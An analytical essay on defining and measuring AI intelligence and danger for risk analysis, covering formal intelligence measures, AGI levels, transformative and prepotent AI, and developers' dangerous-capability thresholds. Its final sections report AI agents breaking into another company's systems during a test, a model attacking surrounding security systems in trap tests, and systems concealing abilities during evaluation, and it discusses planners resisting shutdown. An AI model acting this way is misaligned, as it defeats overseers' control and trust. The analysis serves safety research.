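The C-Test, designed by José Hernández-Orallo, was an earlier and more modest test of this kind. Test-takers continue sequences of letters whose complexity he calculated, which was possible because his measure of complexity also counts how long a program takes to run. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has 12. People have taken the test, with results that Legg and Hutter call reasonable. But it tests only prediction, and an agent that can predict a sequence may still be unable to influence anything.

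The more serious objection is that the ranking of agents depends on an arbitrary choice. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to measure all lengths on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a translator between the two machines. But even ten extra bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter conceded that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

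Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. It describes an environment in which the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, and the other to "hell", where it is 0 forever. Leike and Hutter then choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the total. Any agent that starts with the action that leads to heaven scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, however they perform in other environments.

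With this method, Leike and Hutter can give AIXI a score close to zero by denying it all further reward if it makes its usual first move. They can also bring the score of any strategy a computer could follow, even doing nothing, as close as they like to the maximum by punishing every departure from it. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter agree that the reference machines in these proofs are unnatural, and nobody would choose one in practice. Legg and Hutter found that natural choices of machine made little difference to the ranking of the simple agents in the original paper. But nobody has managed to define "natural". One attempt considered how easily machines can imitate one another, but the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to some agreed machine, but we would still have to choose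 the agreed machine.

Researchers also disagree about whether simplicity should determine the weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. Risk analysts have a separate reason to reject weighting by simplicity, because the length of the program that describes an environment is unrelated to how many people could get hurt there.

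An agent that does well on average over all possible environments may do badly in ours, the only one where it can hurt people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no information about roads. Google's self-driving system would do much better than AIXI on a road but worse in environments unrelated to driving.

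### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) takes a different approach. It measures how strongly a process pushes the world towards the outcomes it prefers, which he calls its optimisation power. The calculation needs two things, the order in which the process ranks the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. We count the outcomes that are at least as good, by the process's own ranking, as the one it achieved. Then we compare that number with the total:

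Optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

A process that only gets into the better half of the possible outcomes has 1 bit of optimisation power. Each further bit halves the size of the target it hits. A process that achieves the best of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes has 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1.

This measure doesn't refer to humans either, since the ranking belongs to the process. It also doesn't require generality, because we can apply it to one domain at a time. In the comments under the essay, a program that plays provably perfect checkers counts as the most powerful optimiser possible for that game, even though it can do nothing else. Yudkowsky requires generality only when he defines intelligence, as efficient optimisation across many domains. He explicitly does not equate intelligence with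 a number of bits in any single domain.

The number of bits depends heavily on how we count outcomes. Suppose a thermostat could leave a room at any of 32 temperatures and achieves the one its owner set. If all 32 count equally, the thermostat has 5 bits of optimisation power. But suppose we instead weight each temperature by how often it would occur with the heating off, and the room would be at the chosen temperature a quarter of the time anyway. The thermostat then has only 2 bits, although it has done the same thing.

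*Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares several proposals of this kind and handles the problem by assuming a default distribution, a set of beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing. This is sensible, but two analysts with different beliefs will get different numbers. The range of outcomes may also have no natural limit. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of searching for a small program that reproduces the human genome. Raising the maximum program size from one gigabyte to ten adds an astronomical number of possibilities without making the search any harder.

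Other comments on the essay show that bits are a poor guide to difficulty. Suppose the goal is to write ten million ones and zeros so that no two neighbours are the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. Many more strings would encode a pleasant song, so writing a song counts as fewer bits, though most of us would find it much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we immediately see the rule. A searcher who tried strings blindly would find it harder than the song.

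Bits of optimisation power are also a poor guide to harm, because they measure how unlikely the goal was, not what the AI destroyed while pursuing it. One commenter imagines an AI whose only goal is to prevent a particular coin from landing heads. It vaporises the coin, then builds an enormous structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is really gone. Since the coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway, the AI has exerted at most about 1 bit of optimisation power.

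Another commenter points out that a fool who learns the password to a huge, forgotten bank account gains more optimisation power than Einstein had. This is a flaw if optimisation power is meant to measure intelligence, but it makes the measure more useful for risk analysis, because access to money or machinery makes an agent more dangerous.

A protein-design model has no obvious preferences of its own, but we could rank possible outputs by its user's preferences. If only one in a million random amino-acid sequences would serve the user's purpose as well as the model's suggestion, the model has provided about 20 bits. This calculation doesn't require knowing how well a human chemist would have done.

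### Learning rather than knowing

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or enough training data. A person who plays chess well had to learn how, so they must be good at learning and can probably learn many other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, whose skill may be better evidence of its programmers' intelligence than of its own. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new skills.

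He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the tasks differ from what it has already met. Suppose two students get the same mark in an Italian exam. One spoke only Japanese and studied for 200 hours, while the other already spoke Spanish and studied for 600. They have the same skill, but the first acquired it far more efficiently.

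Chollet keeps humans as a reference point and says he wants to measure a human-like form of general intelligence. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles that assume only a fixed set of priors, as close as possible to people's innate knowledge. He uses these human priors to make comparisons fair. A test that required English or school mathematics would reward whoever had already learned more of them. People can't get rid of their innate knowledge, so the fairest solution is to give machines the same starting point. A difference in results is then more likely to reflect a difference in learning.

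Legg and Hutter's weights are also a kind of prior, because they are in effect assumptions about which environments an agent is likely to meet. But these assumptions depend on a reference machine that nobody knows how to choose. Although Chollet's priors favour humans, this bias and the reason for it are at least explicit.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Chollet's ARC benchmark compares a system with an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar puzzle, and considers how much data each needs rather than how well each eventually does. This makes it hard for developers to satisfy the definition just by adding training data. But because of this design, the benchmark may measure aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle rather than intelligence in general.

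For risk analysis, skill at specific tasks, which Chollet sets aside, usually matters most. He accepts that performance on a task is the right measure if doing that task is all we want from a system. When the task is harmful, doing it may also be all that an attacker wants. A model that can design a toxin is dangerous however many training examples it needed. Learning efficiency also matters, because it affects how long a safety assessment stays valid. A system that learns quickly may acquire a dangerous skill soon after testers found that it had none.

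### What an average hides

Legg and Hutter's total includes every environment, and under any natural choice of weights an agent can score highly only by doing well in many of them. Their formula doesn't refer to humans, but a high score still requires generality. An example with four environments shows why this is a problem. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, success in the first environment could cause serious harm, and a system becomes dangerous once it scores 0.9 there.

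| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 (hazardous) | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Environment 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Environment 3 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Environment 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| Average with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.708 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the danger level of 0.9 in environment 1 | Yes | No |

With equal weights, the generalist has a clear lead. The specialist overtakes it once the weight of the first environment passes about 0.48. At a weight of 0.7, for example, the specialist's average is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.708. An analyst could therefore make either system look more intelligent by changing the weights, without retesting anything, which is an example of Leike and Hutter's objection. The bottom row stays the same whatever the weights are. With equal weights, the specialist would rank below even a system that scored only 0.3 in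 every environment.

Reporting several scores instead of one doesn't help if each score still leaves out the system's best results. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a separate score for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and tool use. But a family's score is the system's worst result on any set of tests in that family, and a system reaches a given level only if it passes a threshold in every family. If our four environments formed one family, the specialist would score 0.05. A worst-case score is useful to someone who wants to rely on a system and needs to know where it will fail, but it doesn't show the system's best result, which is all an attacker needs.

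The specialist is not always the more dangerous of the two. Suppose an attack has four steps, one in each environment, and we can treat the scores as independent chances of success. The generalist completes the attack with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. The specialist almost always completes the first step but almost always fails at each of the other three, so its chance of completing the attack is only about 1 in 8,000. Which system is more dangerous depends on whether the harm requires one skill or several, so we can't determine it from an average score.

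### Generality as a separate number

If generality can be important but doesn't always go with skill, it makes sense to measure the two separately. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) do this in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* by looking at how an agent's successes are spread over tasks of increasing difficulty. No agent with limited resources can succeed at everything, so they call an agent general if it succeeds at all kinds of tasks up to some level of difficulty. Capability is how much the agent can do, and generality is how consistently its failures follow difficulty.

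An example with four kinds of task, each with ten levels of difficulty, shows the difference between capability and generality. One agent solves all four kinds up to level 5 and nothing harder. Another solves one kind up to level 10, two kinds up to level 3 and the last kind up to level 4. Both solve 20 tasks, so they are equally capable overall. But the second agent is much less general, because it fails at some fairly easy tasks and succeeds at some very hard ones.

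Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their two measures, generality and capability, to humans, other animals, machines and groups working together. They found that some very specialised individuals had high capability and some general ones had little. Unlike IQ, neither measure compares an individual with the rest of a population. However, both depend on how we define difficulty. If a task counts as difficult because most people fail it, the measures still depend on humans. Calculating difficulty, as the C-Test does, would avoid this, but it is hard to see how to do so for a task like persuading a stranger.

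A low generality score combined with high capability would be a useful warning, because it implies that the system is much better at some tasks than at others. But the scores don't identify those tasks. In our example, the second agent gets the same two scores whether it is best at crossword puzzles or at breaking into computer networks.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, apply this kind of measurement to safety research and add a third quantity, control, which concerns how much a system can affect its environment and itself. They object to dividing the subject into opposites, such as specialised and general AI, or the near-term hazards of limited systems and the long-term hazards of superintelligence. They suggest treating generality, capability and control as matters of degree and describing risks in terms of all three. Deep Blue, for example, had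 high capability, low generality and almost no control over anything but a chessboard. An equally narrow and skilled program that ran a power grid would differ only in control, but would deserve far more attention. However, this position paper offers a way to organise the analysis rather than evidence about which combinations cause harm.

The most widely used scheme with separate scales is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. They modeled it on the numbered levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe its two axes as performance, which is the depth of a system's abilities compared with human performance, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard.

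Performance runs from Level 0, which means no AI, to Level 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), list the standards for the upper levels:

- Level 2, "Competent", requires a system to match the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, "Expert", requires the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Virtuoso", requires the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "Superhuman", requires a system to outperform everyone.

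A general system must meet these standards across most tasks, and a narrow one only in its own field. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". Rating general and narrow systems separately improves on a single scale, where AlphaGo would rank below a chatbot of average competence.

But Morris and colleagues still rely on humans, since their performance axis measures AI systems against people. Their generality axis is also crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise it for having only two values, narrow and general, and propose five levels based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between narrow and general. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the website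 If Anyone Builds It, argues that generality comes in degrees, and that people are vastly more general than Deep Blue but cannot learn everything.

Systems with uneven abilities are hard to place in such a grid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that systems of around 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI. A language model that writes well but reasons badly could plausibly fit either category, depending on which ability one considers.

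The boxes also don't show which field a narrow system excels in, the detail that matters most for risk. A program that designs toxins better than 99% of chemists would share a box with AlphaGo. The scheme is meant to track progress towards AGI, and its successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), is even more closely tied to people. It lists the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match and says that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance.

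### A profile with its peaks visible

A risk analyst can therefore use a capability profile that gives a separate result for each hazardous task and no overall score. Each result should be the system's best performance, not its average or worst, because an attacker can try many times and keep whatever works. Related tasks should not share a score if a weak result on one could hide a strong result on another.

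The formal measures can improve such a profile but not replace it. Each entry should follow Legg and Hutter in ignoring what happens inside the agent, so that a system isn't marked down for unfamiliar methods. Yudkowsky's calculation suggests comparing each result with what would have happened without the system, which might be more informative than comparing it with a typical person. Chollet's work is a reason to record how much extra training a system needs to learn a new skill, which helps determine how soon to retest it. Human results can still go in a separate column for tasks where people would be the system's opponents or victims. The profile doesn't determine how capable a system must be at a task before it is dangerous, because that depends on what the system could do to the world.

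A profile can only include tasks that somebody thought of testing, so it should have a separate entry for generality. The developers of a specialised system usually know what they trained it to do, which gives an analyst a good idea of where its strongest abilities are. A program trained to play Go, for example, is rarely good at chemistry. A general-purpose model may have a dangerous skill in a field that nobody considered, and the more general it is, the more fields an analyst has to check.

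## Can AI be defined by what it could do to the world?

A capability profile shows how well a system does at each hazardous task, but a high score means little unless we know what someone could do with the system. Several researchers therefore ask how much a system could change the world, and whether anyone could stop it, before asking how many things it can do or whether it resembles a person.

### As large as the industrial revolution

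Open Philanthropy, an American organisation that funds research and charity, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016, when it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority and needed to explain what sort of AI it meant. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the most significant developments in history and asked whether AI could produce anything as large. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to either revolution.

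Because "comparable" leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- The AI could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, without their help, and that technology becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- The AI could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of all wages.
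- The AI is itself the main driver of the transition, as a very advanced surveillance system or autonomous weapon might be.

Only the description about jobs clearly requires breadth. Karnofsky mentioned AI that speeds up a few highly important areas of science but has little ability elsewhere, and AI that makes surveillance far more powerful because people no longer have to interpret all the data. He was unsure whether the surveillance AI would count as transformative, since that would depend on how things turned out. He thought an AGI or a superintelligence would probably be transformative, but that a system could also be transformative while lacking many human abilities.

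Karnofsky's definition also affected his forecast. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%, partly because there seemed to be many ways to reach it, not all of which required copying most of what a human brain does.

The standard is extremely high, and Open Philanthropy later published a short note to make this clear because other people use "transformative" for much smaller changes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One was based on the system's breadth rather than its effects, describing AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

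To sort this out, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone turned to economic history. They concluded that all transformative changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. An attempt to abolish electricity today, for example, would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Transformative changes differ, however, in how many parts of life they affect and in how extreme they are. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use these differences to distinguish three levels:

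| Level | Practically irreversible change that is... | Historical comparison | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms, AI-driven surveillance |
| Transformative AI | broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate by ordinary conversation |
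| Radically transformative AI | broad, and extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky's definition covers only the top level. The bottom level is more useful for studying specialised systems because it includes technologies that are enormously important in just one field. Nuclear weapons permanently changed relations between great powers but did not change daily life the way electricity did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that existing AI could reach this level through wider use alone.

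The word "narrowly" describes the effect, not the system. A general-purpose model could have a narrow effect if only armies used it, while a specialised program that only designed much better batteries could have a broad effect, since it would change transport, housing and war. Even the top level does not require a single system with broad abilities. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that many separate services might be enough if together they could do most jobs.

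A risk analyst can't use these levels to measure danger, because they measure how large a change is, not whether it is bad. Electricity qualifies, and so would an AI system that eradicated most diseases. Serious harm may not qualify if people can repair it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems for this reason, arguing that humanity has made much progress on such problems and so can reverse them to a significant degree. A cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a month would presumably not qualify either, but risk analysts would still consider it.

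### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also start from a very large effect, but add the condition that nobody can stop it. Their concern is human extinction, which they argue AI could cause without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. Other researchers dispute this claim.

Critch and Krueger define "AI system" unusually broadly, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units, or their makers, cooperate with one another. The collection might be a tool, an agent, a crowd of agents or none of these. The definition does not require a dangerous system to have a single mind with its own goals, or even a single owner.

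Two groups of developers could create a danger that neither intended. For example, one group might release a powerful system that manages an online service for developing AI but is not a threat to humanity because it lacks some crucial ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the first group's system finds and uses it. Anyone who had examined either product alone might have declared it safe.

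Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent, an existing English word for "very powerful" or "predominant", if its deployment would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- The transformation is at least as impactful as humanity. Its effects are at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- The transformation is unstoppable to humanity. No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. Changing the form of the transformation doesn't count as stopping it.

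The first condition corresponds roughly to Karnofsky's transformative AI, so prepotent AI is roughly transformative AI that people cannot stop. The second condition requires that even a united humanity could not stop it. If AI systems were wrecking the climate, and people could switch them off but kept arguing about who should go first, those systems would not be prepotent. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that humanity might die out this way, while still having the means to survive, but they do not focus on such cases.

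They list several kinds of ability that might make a system prepotent:

- Technological autonomy is the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research and engineering. A system with this ability might build other systems that are prepotent. It might also expand its own industry until people could no more resist it than other animals can resist ours.
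- Replication speed is the ability to make copies and consume the Earth's resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene.
- Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger point out that one man's words did much to bring about the Holocaust.

These abilities differ in how much generality they require. Technological autonomy comes close to AGI, since a system would have to be good at many things to outperform the world's scientists and engineers combined. Social acumen requires knowledge of people and politics but no skill at engineering. Replication speed requires the least generality, and Critch and Krueger illustrate it with a virus.

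A virus can destroy a large organism as a side effect of taking its cells apart for material to make more viruses. The virus is not more intelligent than its host in any natural sense. It only needs to overwhelm or evade the host's immune system, which Critch and Krueger call a "domain-specific problem".

A virus can destroy a far more intelligent host, so one thing doesn't have to be more intelligent overall than another to destroy it. This doesn't show that anyone could build a comparable machine, or how likely such a machine would be to destroy civilisation. A virus finds nearly everything it needs to copy itself inside the host's cells, while a physical machine would need energy, raw materials and something like a factory. Software is closer to a virus because it can spread to computers that already exist. Civilisation also differs from an immune system, because its defenders can work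 out what is happening and invent a new response.

Critch and Krueger accept that a superintelligence could probably threaten humanity and that the concept simplifies some arguments, but they don't start from it for two reasons. First, Bostrom's definition requires superiority in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom, and a system may not need all of these to be dangerous. Second, when Bostrom argues that nobody could stop a superintelligence, he seems to assume that it would behave like a rational agent, choosing actions to achieve its goals. Critch and Krueger prefer to look for "minimum viable existential risks", the smallest sets of abilities that could threaten human survival.

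They also quote a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that a bottle factory programmed to maximise production may bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouses with bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The owner loses control because he finds out too late, even though the factory has no general intelligence and no wish to resist him.

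Prepotence depends on people as well as on the system. Critch and Krueger describe a case in which a war or other disaster weakens humanity's ability to control or survive a system already in use, so the system becomes deadly without any internal change. In terms of the risk equation, prepotence therefore includes both the hazard and people's ability to cope with it. An analyst can't determine whether a system is prepotent by testing the software alone.

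A prepotent system does not have to be harmful, since people might still be able to steer a transformation they cannot stop. But Critch and Krueger think it would probably be fatal unless developers made a great effort to prevent this. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can already work in space and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would remove something people need if they continued for long enough. Critch and Krueger call this the human fragility argument, and say that without a rigorous theory of human safety nobody can tell how much effort would be enough.

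By focusing on losing control of AI, Critch and Krueger leave out the danger that advanced AI could help people develop new weapons, including chemical and biological ones. They call these "hazardous deliverables" and say their technical proposals do not explicitly address them. This danger matters a great deal for specialised systems. A protein-design model that helped someone make a pathogen would not itself be transforming the Earth, so their approach could easily miss the danger it posed.

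### Systems that make plans

Other researchers define dangerous AI by its properties. In a 2022 paper on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith concentrates on systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) describes agentic planning as the ability to form a chain of actions in pursuit of a goal. Strategic awareness is an understanding of the world in terms of power and the capacity to influence outcomes.

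Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability does not require generality, since a system can meet it by being superb at a few powerful tasks. But his requirement of agentic planning brings back the goal-directed agent that Critch and Krueger tried to avoid. His requirement of strategic awareness may also bring back some generality, because a system that knows only about a narrow subject, such as proteins, can hardly understand who has power in the world.

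Planning matters to these researchers because some intermediate steps help with almost any goal. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and it can usually do more with more money or computing power. A capable planner might therefore resist shutdown and acquire resources even if its makers gave it a harmless goal. This worry applies only to systems that make plans.

Matteucci and colleagues group agentic planning and strategic awareness with similar traits from other writers, and call the cluster "Property X". They expect serious danger from systems that are both highly capable and high in Property X. They compare capability to the total electricity power stations can generate, and Property X to carbon emissions. A large supply of clean electricity does not harm the climate, and one dirty power station makes little difference, but a large supply of dirty electricity is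 dangerous.

The researchers also rated some well-known systems. They gave AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, a rating of none to low. ChatGPT got low to medium, although this was the 2023 version, from before OpenAI's models worked as agents for long periods. CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, got medium. Gato, a DeepMind system that could play video games, caption pictures and control a robot arm, got high.

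Matteucci and colleagues base these ratings partly on how many fields a system works in. They mention AlphaFold's "narrow domain of application" and CICERO's "restricted domain", while Gato's range of domains counts in its favor. Generality therefore affects the ratings even though it isn't one of the properties in the cluster. They expect that other experts would give similar ratings but report no test of this, and they admit that nobody has yet found a way to measure Property X directly.

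They explicitly exclude systems low in Property X, "even if they could be hazardous". This makes sense given their aim of identifying systems that are dangerous regardless of who uses them. They also think society could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from systems low in Property X, such as protein-structure predictors. But a risk analyst who used Property X as a general definition of dangerous AI would overlook every system that is dangerous only because of what its user wants.

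The definitions so far make quite different demands:

| Definition | Must the system have broad abilities? | Must it pursue goals? | How are humans involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Not necessarily | No | Past changes to human society set the standard |
| Narrowly transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | No | No | People must be unable to reverse the change |
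| Prepotent AI (Critch and Krueger) | No | No | Humanity's effect on the Earth sets the standard, and people must be unable to stop the change |
| Carlsmith's three properties | Not explicitly | Yes | The best human performance sets the standard |
| Property X (Matteucci and colleagues) | No, but breadth raises the rating | Yes | No direct comparison |

### Rating danger without settling AGI

AI companies need a criterion they can apply to a particular model before they release it. Several now use dangerous-capability thresholds. A developer names a hazardous field, sets a level of skill in that field, and requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches that level.

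Under OpenAI's set of thresholds, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical, the highest level in cybersecurity, if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. The other is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

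In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. It had rated earlier models High, one level below. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical.

The evidence came from tests of increasing realism. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

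Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both. In the browser, it combined the flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user's account complete control.

Neither of OpenAI's conditions mentions human-level intelligence or requires a broad range of abilities. A program that could only find and exploit software flaws would meet the first condition. The conditions involve humans only in that the model must work without their help and the targets have whatever protection human defenders have given them.

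OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Whether it was also an AGI was disputed. The foundation ARC Prize, which runs the successors to Chollet's puzzle test, had tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results, because the score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that is the same for all companies' models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing a long session.

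With OpenAI's methods, Astra also needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels. This result is relevant because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and ARC Prize had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop thought the evidence for calling Astra an AGI was still lacking.

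OpenAI was able to impose safeguards on Astra without first settling which harness is fairer or whether games can demonstrate general intelligence, which people could argue about for years. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release and initially restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also trained Astra to refuse more of the harmful requests that users disguise to get past its restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

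Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons of these kinds. CB-2, the higher threshold, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise and judgement to develop. Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 5.5, its leading model at the time, with the safeguards for CB-1 but judged that it did not reach CB-2.

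Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 "as having CB-1 capabilities", which is a cautious way to apply a threshold. A company doesn't have to prove that a model would help a would-be poisoner before adding filters to block such help. It can also do more than the threshold requires. Although Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2, Anthropic gave it broader safeguards than its earlier models had. These safeguards restrict some biology research that could be used for harm as well as good.

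Anthropic also rates Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model meant for jobs such as summarising documents, at CB-1. It is much less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so a definition that covered only the most advanced models would have excluded it.

Anthropic's reasoning about CB-2, the higher threshold, relies more on a single scale of overall capability. It concluded that Haiku 5.5 and another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not reach CB-2 partly because they were less capable than models that had not reached it either. This is sensible for models that one company has built in similar ways. Yet on one part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions in cells, Haiku beat two larger models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, though it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. A low rank in overall capability would give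 no reassurance about a model that a biology laboratory had trained only on RNA.

Astra and all the Claude models are general-purpose AI. Their ratings show that people can assess danger without first agreeing on what AGI is. But the ratings are not evidence that narrow systems can be dangerous, since the broad knowledge that helps Astra write an essay may also help it understand an operating system. The companies also rated their own products, based largely on their own tests.

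### Knowing in time

If we define AI by its effects, we may not learn that a system qualifies until it is too late. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to avoid this by defining each level by a system's potential to cause change, since nobody can be certain in advance what change it will cause. But someone still has to estimate that potential, which is also difficult.

Critch and Krueger treat this problem as one of their main types of risk, which they call "unrecognized prepotence." Developers might release a prepotent system because they never checked for prepotence or checked badly. They might also release a system that becomes prepotent later, while they are not watching it or do not understand what they see. In either case, their safety work would rest on a false idea of what the system could do, so it would be more likely to fail.

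A system might conceal its abilities during testing, even without intending to. If developers keep rejecting versions that show dangerous skills, the versions they keep may be those whose skills are hard to detect. Critch and Krueger conclude that recognising prepotence would require a rigorous scientific theory that accounts for such concealment.

Developers can avoid some of this by testing for skills instead of waiting for effects. OpenAI warned in August that Astra might reach Critical, confirmed it on 1 September and released the model two days later. It only had to show that Astra could break into well-protected systems, not predict what attackers would do with it. Anthropic's habit of treating a model as dangerous without waiting for proof also helps somewhat, because uncertainty then leads to more caution instead of less.

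But AI can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI says its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI now requires safeguards against unauthorised actions during development as well as after release. It also set traps to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was very hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. A threshold based on skill alone would not reveal this difference, because Astra, the more skilled model, behaved better.

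Testing before release also can't rule out the case of the two groups whose products become dangerous only in combination, or show what happens if people's defences later weaken. A rating therefore applies to a system at a particular time, with the tools and surroundings that existed then. Someone has to repeat the assessment when these change.

### Dangers nobody has listed

Thresholds cover only the fields someone has thought of. A company with rules for cyberattacks and biological weapons might have no rule for a system that can manipulate an election or destabilise a stock market. Maas recommended definitions of this kind but noted that nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance.

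Definitions by effect do much better here. A system is prepotent if it transforms the Earth unstoppably, by any means, so the definition would cover a danger that nobody had imagined in 2020. However, there is no test for prepotence, and a developer who promised never to release a prepotent system would not know what to measure. A threshold such as OpenAI's is easier to apply because it specifies particular achievements, but it covers only those.

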